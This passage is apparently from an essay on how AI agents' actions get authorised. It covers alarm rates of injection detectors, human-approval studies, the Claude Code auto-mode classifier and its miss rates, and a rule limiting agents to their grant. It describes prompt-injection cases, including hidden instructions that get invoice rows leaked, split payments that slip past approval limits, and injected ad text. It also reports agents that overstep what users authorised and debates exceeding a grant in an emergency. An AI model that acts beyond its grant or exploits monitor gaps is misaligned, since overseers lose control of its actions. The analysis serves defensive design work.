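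A reviewer would reject about 11 false alarms for each real one, and ten attacks would never raise an alarm. Even a detector that caught every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 0.09% of legitimate actions. The monitor that Gao and colleagues built from attention weights flagged 6.7%, so only about 1.4% of its alarms would be real at this rate of attack.

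The result depends on how common attacks are. If one in ten emails to a public inbox contained an injected instruction, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Most companies probably don't know their attack rate, and without it they can't work out how likely an alarm is to be correct.

### Passing the check to a person

The usual way to handle a doubtful case is to ask a person, but people approve many requests they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from supplier invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the detailed rows into a file, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable,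 so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
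| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers clearly made better decisions when they had more information, but they also took twice as long, and their reported workload rose from 27.3 to 43.0 on a 100-point scale. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, because after statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

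Reviewing the 1,089 alarms in the earlier example would take about ten hours at 33.2 seconds each. If reviewers approved 24.2% of the 90 real attacks among them, 22 would go through, and the detector and reviewers together would stop 68 of the original 100. The result could well be worse in practice. Half the requests that Hossain and colleagues' participants saw were unsafe, but only one in 12 would be here, so these reviewers would learn to expect false alarms.

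Yan tested people without a software background on a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these seven. Some of those approvals may not have been errors, because a user has the authority to extend a grant and some may have wanted the pass. Still, the result shows that users who are prompted for approval often authorise actions that were the agent's idea.

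Another 35 participants each set four rules in advance, for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still required a prompt. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably shorter. They also approved 66.8% of the requests that went too far. The rules may not have caused this higher approval rate, because Yan recruited some of the group separately and participants saw only the prompts their own rules produced.

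Neither experiment lasted long enough to show people getting tired. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) comes closer, using records of people reviewing agent-written code. Over time, reviewers approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments, and those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. The paper favours habit as the explanation, assuming that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. But it is sensible to inspect less when the work is good, and the paper accepts that some of the decline may be rational.

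People can also avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what a command would do. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often the same settings caused no trouble.

Fatigue also makes the evidence for inferred trust less reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to deliver. An agent that learns from these approvals, as Hedwig does, could mistake a developer's fatigue for trust and ask even less often.

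Asking for approval less often is worthwhile if the remaining questions are the important ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a system that tied each approval to an exact action. It needed an average of 0.75 prompts per harmless AgentDojo task and completed all 97 tasks, although the approvers were simulated. In another test, an attacker split a payment into pieces too small to need approval and succeeded every time. After the policy included a limit on the total, the attack never succeeded. The limit required no extra prompts because it was part of the grant.

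### Does undecidability defeat static permissions?

Shi and colleagues, in the December 2025 survey *SoK* (they are a different group from Progent's designers), argue that no amount of checking could make fixed permissions safe. They define an agent as safe if it will never, on any input, generate actions that violate its permissions. The proof that no program can decide this in general works as follows:

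1. Suppose a perfect verifier exists that can tell whether any given agent is safe.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Build an agent that ignores outside instructions, simulates M running on w, and deletes the whole file system if and only if M finishes.
3. If the verifier finds this agent unsafe, M must finish on w. If it finds the agent safe, M must run forever.
4. The verifier could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input. Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible, so the verifier can't exist.

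The proof is sound, but it concerns predictions about arbitrary agents. Someone could still prove that a particular agent is safe, such as one that does nothing, an example Shi and colleagues mention. The proof also assumes an agent that can compute for an unlimited time. Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable in principle, though trying every possible input would still be infeasible.

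A company can check each action when the agent requests it, without having to predict what the agent will do. If the agent asks to delete the file system, the software compares the request with the list of permitted actions and refuses it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains that such a monitor can enforce rules whose violation is apparent from the steps taken so far, because it can stop the program at the forbidden step. For example, it can enforce "Never pay an account outside the register", but not a rule that the agent must eventually pay every supplier, because no single step breaks that rule.

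Shi and colleagues extend the argument to systems that judge each action in context. A harmless command to list files may be preparation for deleting them, and recognising this in advance would require predicting everything the agent will do next. But a monitor can allow the listing and refuse the deletion. It needs a record of earlier steps only when permitted steps add up to something forbidden, as with the auditor's file, and it can keep one. The software behind Hossain and colleagues' prompts kept such a record and detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked what it detected, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

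The example of an agent that uses its permission to read email to collect password reset links is harder to answer, because a monitor that checks only for that permission will allow it. But the permission is too broad, and a narrower one could exclude messages that contain reset links.

Shi and colleagues also point out that no program can determine, for every possible input, whether the input will make an agent depart from what its user intended. This is a greater difficulty for inferred trust than for explicit authorisation, because an agent that decides for itself whether a source is safe to act on is trying to answer much the same question. It can still be right often enough to be useful, but only trials can show how often, and no number of trials can prove that it is always right.

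## How can lists and inference be combined?

An organisation can list the sources and actions that matter most and let a model judge the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this in a setting called auto mode. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had chosen otherwise. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, makes many of these decisions instead of the user.

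### The lists in auto mode

A coding agent usually works in a repository, a folder of code with a record of every change. Most repositories have remotes, which are copies on a server where programmers send their changes. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier by default trusts only the working folder and the repository's configured remotes. An administrator can add the company's other repositories, storage, internal websites and services to this list. The classifier treats any destination not on the list as a place where data might leak.

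The entries are ordinary prose, so a model has to interpret even the list. Claude Code can also draft entries from the project's files and the servers in the agent's recent commands. The user then accepts or discards the whole draft. Accepting it is explicit authorisation, but a user who skims it may authorise a server that only the agent chose to contact.

The classifier ignores auto mode rules in a repository's own settings files, because a stranger who published a repository could otherwise include permissions for it. But it does read CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file for Claude. Anthropic's example of such an instruction is a restriction, "never force push" (a force push overwrites the history on the server). A stranger could put a more permissive instruction in the same file, and this is harder to prevent without losing the project's legitimate instructions.

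The classifier applies its rules in this order:

1. It blocks anything that matches a "hard deny" rule, such as the one against sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asked for it.
2. It provisionally blocks destructive actions on a "soft deny" list, such as force pushes.
3. It lifts a soft block if the action falls under a listed exception.
4. It also lifts a soft block if the user's message specifically describes the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does.

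A developer's own exception can override a company's soft rule, so Anthropic tells administrators to put limits that must always hold in a separate deny list. Ordinary software applies this list before the classifier runs, and nobody but the administrators can override it.

The defaults have also changed. In March 2026 the soft deny list included pushing directly to a repository's main branch, the shared version of the code. The current defaults allow it, so a company that relied on the earlier rule would now have to add its own.

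### How the classifier judges an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how the mode checks each action. Software allows tools that only read or search, and commands that match narrow rules the user has set. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If the result is to block, the classifier checks the same material again, this time with written reasoning.

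The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. (A separate detector scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.)

Under this design, the classifier can't see where the agent got a value. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. Similarly, if it were checking a purchasing agent, an account number from the supplier register would look the same as one from Harlow's email. Integrity labels would supply the missing information without exposing the classifier to the email's wording, so the two methods should work well together.

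When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is present.

### Missed and false blocks

Anthropic tested the classifier before the launch. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Test | Quick decision only | With the second look |
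|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, among 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, among 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

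In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged how far the user's consent extended. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic hasn't found wording for the classifier's instructions that fixes these mistakes without doing more harm than good.

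BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of this weakness, using 128 scenarios in which requests, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs, varied in how specific they were. Claude Code took 253 actions, and a judge model, with some human checking, decided that 142 of them should have been blocked. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%) and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions. The reported rates imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier because earlier steps had already allowed them. The test used an older model and unusually ambiguous requests, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The result does suggest that the 17% figure depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want.

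### Why Anthropic made it the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the default for terminal sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two main reasons for the change: the agent can work for longer without interruption, and manual approval was protecting users less than it appeared to. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

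Anthropic then compared auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers also refused less often as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more.

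Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both checks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89% to 89.6%, so adding a routine human click to auto mode would gain very little.

A second comparison used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

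Anthropic, which sells the product, conducted or commissioned all of these measurements. The testers in the first experiment were working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than people working with their own database. In the second comparison, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. The gap in the first experiment is still large enough to make it hard to believe that people are safer when they approve actions by clicking as they ordinarily do. But that experiment compares auto mode with inattentive approval, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

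Two outside companies ran attacks for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, not adapted to the ones tested.

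### Dividing trust by risk

Auto mode's classifier can only allow or block, and it asks the user mainly when the agent gets stuck. In the proposal by Shi and colleagues to divide trust by risk, asking is the normal response to a middling ratio:

(T_B × T_I) / R

The inputs break down as follows:

- T_B, trust in the agent's information, is the product of scores for the information's origin, the model's certainty, and whether repeated attempts give consistent answers.
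- T_I, trust in the intended action, is the product of scores for the tool and for the safety of what the tool returns.
- R, the risk, is the highest of three scores, for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the damage could spread.

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to pay Harlow £2,300 and could take the account number from the register or from the email. The company's rule is that the agent acts on a score of 1.2 or above and refuses on a score below 0.8. All the scores here are invented.

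| Input | Register | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Certainty × consistency | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trust in the action (T_I) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Risk (R) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ratio | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| Response | Pay | Ask |

These sensible-looking responses depend on numbers that somebody chose. If the company gives the email's origin 0.85, because the address is correct and Harlow has sent 40 sound invoices, the ratio becomes 1.21 and the agent pays the new account. If the company gives the origin 0.55, the agent refuses. If it rates the risk of any payment at 0.9, the register's ratio falls to 0.95 and the agent asks about every routine invoice.

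Certainty and consistency are the easiest of these inputs to measure, since software can look at the probabilities the model assigns to its output and run the same question several times. But both scores reflect how clearly the model understood the email, so a well-written forgery would score as high as a genuine message. Irreversibility could be based on the cost of recovery. The score for origin matters most here, and it would need a record of how often emails about new accounts turned out to be genuine. Most companies will have seen too few of these emails to estimate that rate.

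Shi and colleagues assign the values in their two cases by hand, and the results show how difficult calibration is. In one, a phone agent buying tickets taps the screen so fast that payment apps freeze the user's account. Shi and colleagues set the risk at 0.9 and the threshold for acting at 1.2. Even with perfect trust, the ratio of trust to risk would be 1/0.9, or 1.11, so the agent could never complete such a purchase by itself, even if it tapped slowly. In the other case, hidden text in an advertisement instructs an agent to transfer money. The ratio is 0.027, which means refusal under their rule, but their system asks the user to confirm. They present the framework as a way to organise research rather than a rigid guide, and they list attack-resistant measures of confidence among the unsolved problems.

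An agent could decide whether to ask someone before paying by comparing the costs in money. If asking takes £3 of a person's time and a wrong payment loses £2,300, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong payment exceeds 3/2,300, or about 0.13%. An agent would need very good evidence to put the chance below that when acting on an email about a new account.

The ratio also leaves out authority, and almost any source passes if the risk is small enough. The formula could help an agent decide when to ask about an action that a grant already permits, but it can't determine what the grant permits.

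### Choosing within a grant

A simple rule for combining the two approaches is that an agent may use inference to make choices within the permissions it has been granted, but not to extend those permissions. Zhou and Zhang draw this distinction, and Progent enforces part of it by requiring approval before an agent's permissions grow.

The rule can be stated more exactly. Let G be the set of actions that the grant permits, and let a(e) be the action the agent chooses after reading evidence e. Then

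a(e) ∈ G for every e, and e can't change G

The agent may use any judgement in choosing a(e), because software only has to check that the result is in G. This works if G is written in terms software can check. If the grant is "clean up the PR", a model has to decide what G contains, and a mistaken interpretation extends the grant without anyone noticing. Auto mode's instructions comply with the rule, since they treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier's misses show how often a model can break such a rule while trying to apply it.

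The full written grant from earlier already limits what the purchasing agent's five sources can authorise. Under the rule, the agent still has some freedom with each of them:

- **The manager's message.** The agent can work out what the manager probably meant by "this month's" invoices. If an invoice is dated 30 September but arrived in October, the agent should leave it out and ask, because paying it might fall outside the grant.
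- **The supplier register.** If the register has two accounts for a supplier, one for pounds and one for euros, the agent can infer from the invoice which to use. The grant covers both.
- **The supplier's email.** The agent can treat the email as a reason to hold the payment and tell the manager.
- **The wiki page.** If the page recommends a format for payment references, the agent can follow it, since the grant leaves the wording open.
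- **The deliveries agent's message.** The message can prompt the agent to check invoice 1047 first and, if the finance director's approval is in the invoice record, to pay it today. The grant sets a deadline but no order.

An agent's choices can still do harm when the grant allows them. If the £40,000 limit is nearly used up, a supplier who can influence the order of payments can get paid while another may not. The company could prevent this by specifying the payment order in the grant, but only if it anticipated the problem.

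### A listed source that someone has compromised

Suppose a thief gets into the register and replaces Harlow's account number. The payment is now within the grant, so the rule allows it. Software has the same problem with packages, the ready-made components that programs depend on. In March, auto mode's default exceptions let Claude install any package already on the project's own list. Willison (2026) points out in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this wouldn't have protected a project from LiteLLM, a listed package that attackers had compromised that same morning, unless the project had fixed which version to install.

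Inference can also give an agent reason not to act on an authorised source. An agent might notice that Harlow's entry in the register changed yesterday, an hour after an email asked for the same change, and hold the payment. It doesn't need extra authority for this if the grant lets it hold doubtful payments. A wrong guess only delays a payment, although an attacker could use false warnings to delay a competitor's payments. Auto mode's classifier couldn't make this check because it never reads the register's contents, so the agent or a separate monitor would have to do it.

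Neither approach reliably catches a thief who changes the register entry and waits a month before sending an invoice. The payment limit and a phone call after every change to the register would offer better protection against this.

### An urgent task that needs an unlisted source

Now suppose Harlow really has changed banks. At 5 pm on 30 October, an hour before the grant expires, the bank rejects the payment to the old account. Unless Harlow gets the money tonight, it will stop deliveries, which would cost the company £20,000. The manager isn't answering, and the email is the only source for the new account details.

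Even if there is a one in ten chance that the email is false, paying risks an average loss of £230 to avoid a loss of £20,000. An employee might well pay and explain later. The rule forbids the agent to do so, although following it is probably more expensive in this case. Defenders of the rule should acknowledge that cost.

However, the agent's estimate is only as reliable as its evidence. If the threat to stop deliveries came from the email, a thief may have chosen the £20,000 figure along with the account number. If an agent may exceed its authorisation whenever the stakes seem high enough, outsiders have a reason to make their requests seem urgent.

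It is better to write emergency terms into the grant. The manager could allow the finance director's deputy to confirm a new account by phone and approve one payment of up to £3,000. The agent can then use its judgement to recognise an emergency and contact the deputy, who decides whether to approve the payment. If the company hasn't written such terms, the agent should try to reach everyone who has authority to approve the payment, prepare it for quick approval and tell Harlow what is happening.

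The rule is less restrictive when an agent only needs to read something. A coding agent dealing with an outage may find the answer on an unlisted website, and a grant can safely let the agent read widely if it has no secrets to leak. Running a script from that website would need separate permission.

### Who should make the final decision?

The strongest supporters of lists want software outside the model to make the final decision about what an agent may do. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, an article for the network company Cloudflare, argues that developers should reduce what an agent can do so that there is less to judge. In his design, a task's permissions can shrink as the agent works but never grow, and further access requires a newly authorised task. In his example, a finance agent is about to read a confidential report. Before the model receives it, the software removes the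 agent's access to an outside support desk. When planted text later leads the agent to try to send account records there, the request fails. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block harmless work and that the design can't stop leaks through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised. He doesn't report any trials of how much work the design would block.

Specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute are just as firm, writing in guidance covered by Help Net Security that "the model is never the control." They want software to refuse every tool call that no rule permits, and they want high-impact actions to go to a person however confident the system is. They let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high, so they also accept inference where mistakes do little harm.

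Shi and colleagues object that fixed permissions can't respond when a permitted action becomes dangerous. The ticket-buying agent is a good example because it had permission to tap the screen and was doing what its user wanted. A fixed limit on tapping speed would have prevented the freeze, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem.

One practical reason to rely on model judgement is that much of what developers want to forbid can't be written as a list. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules in CLAUDE.md files. It estimated, using an automated method, that Claude Code's built-in permission rules could enforce 16.6% of them, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. For instance, permission patterns can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because they don't inspect what a file contains. Strict controls can also lead people to turn them off. According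 to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards disabling permission checks entirely. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

These positions overlap. Anthropic accepts that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases, and says it has put most of its engineering effort into containment, which limits what an agent can reach whatever the model decides. Silverlock allows that a model's reading of intent can inform a decision about risk. They disagree about actions that are both hard to describe in a rule and hard to undo, such as deleting old branches that may belong to someone else. Auto mode leaves many of these to the classifier, while Silverlock and the AWS and SANS authors would refuse them or send them to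 a person. Given Anthropic's own figures for missed overeager actions, the case for refusal or human review is stronger wherever the loss would be serious, provided the person receives few enough requests to read each one.
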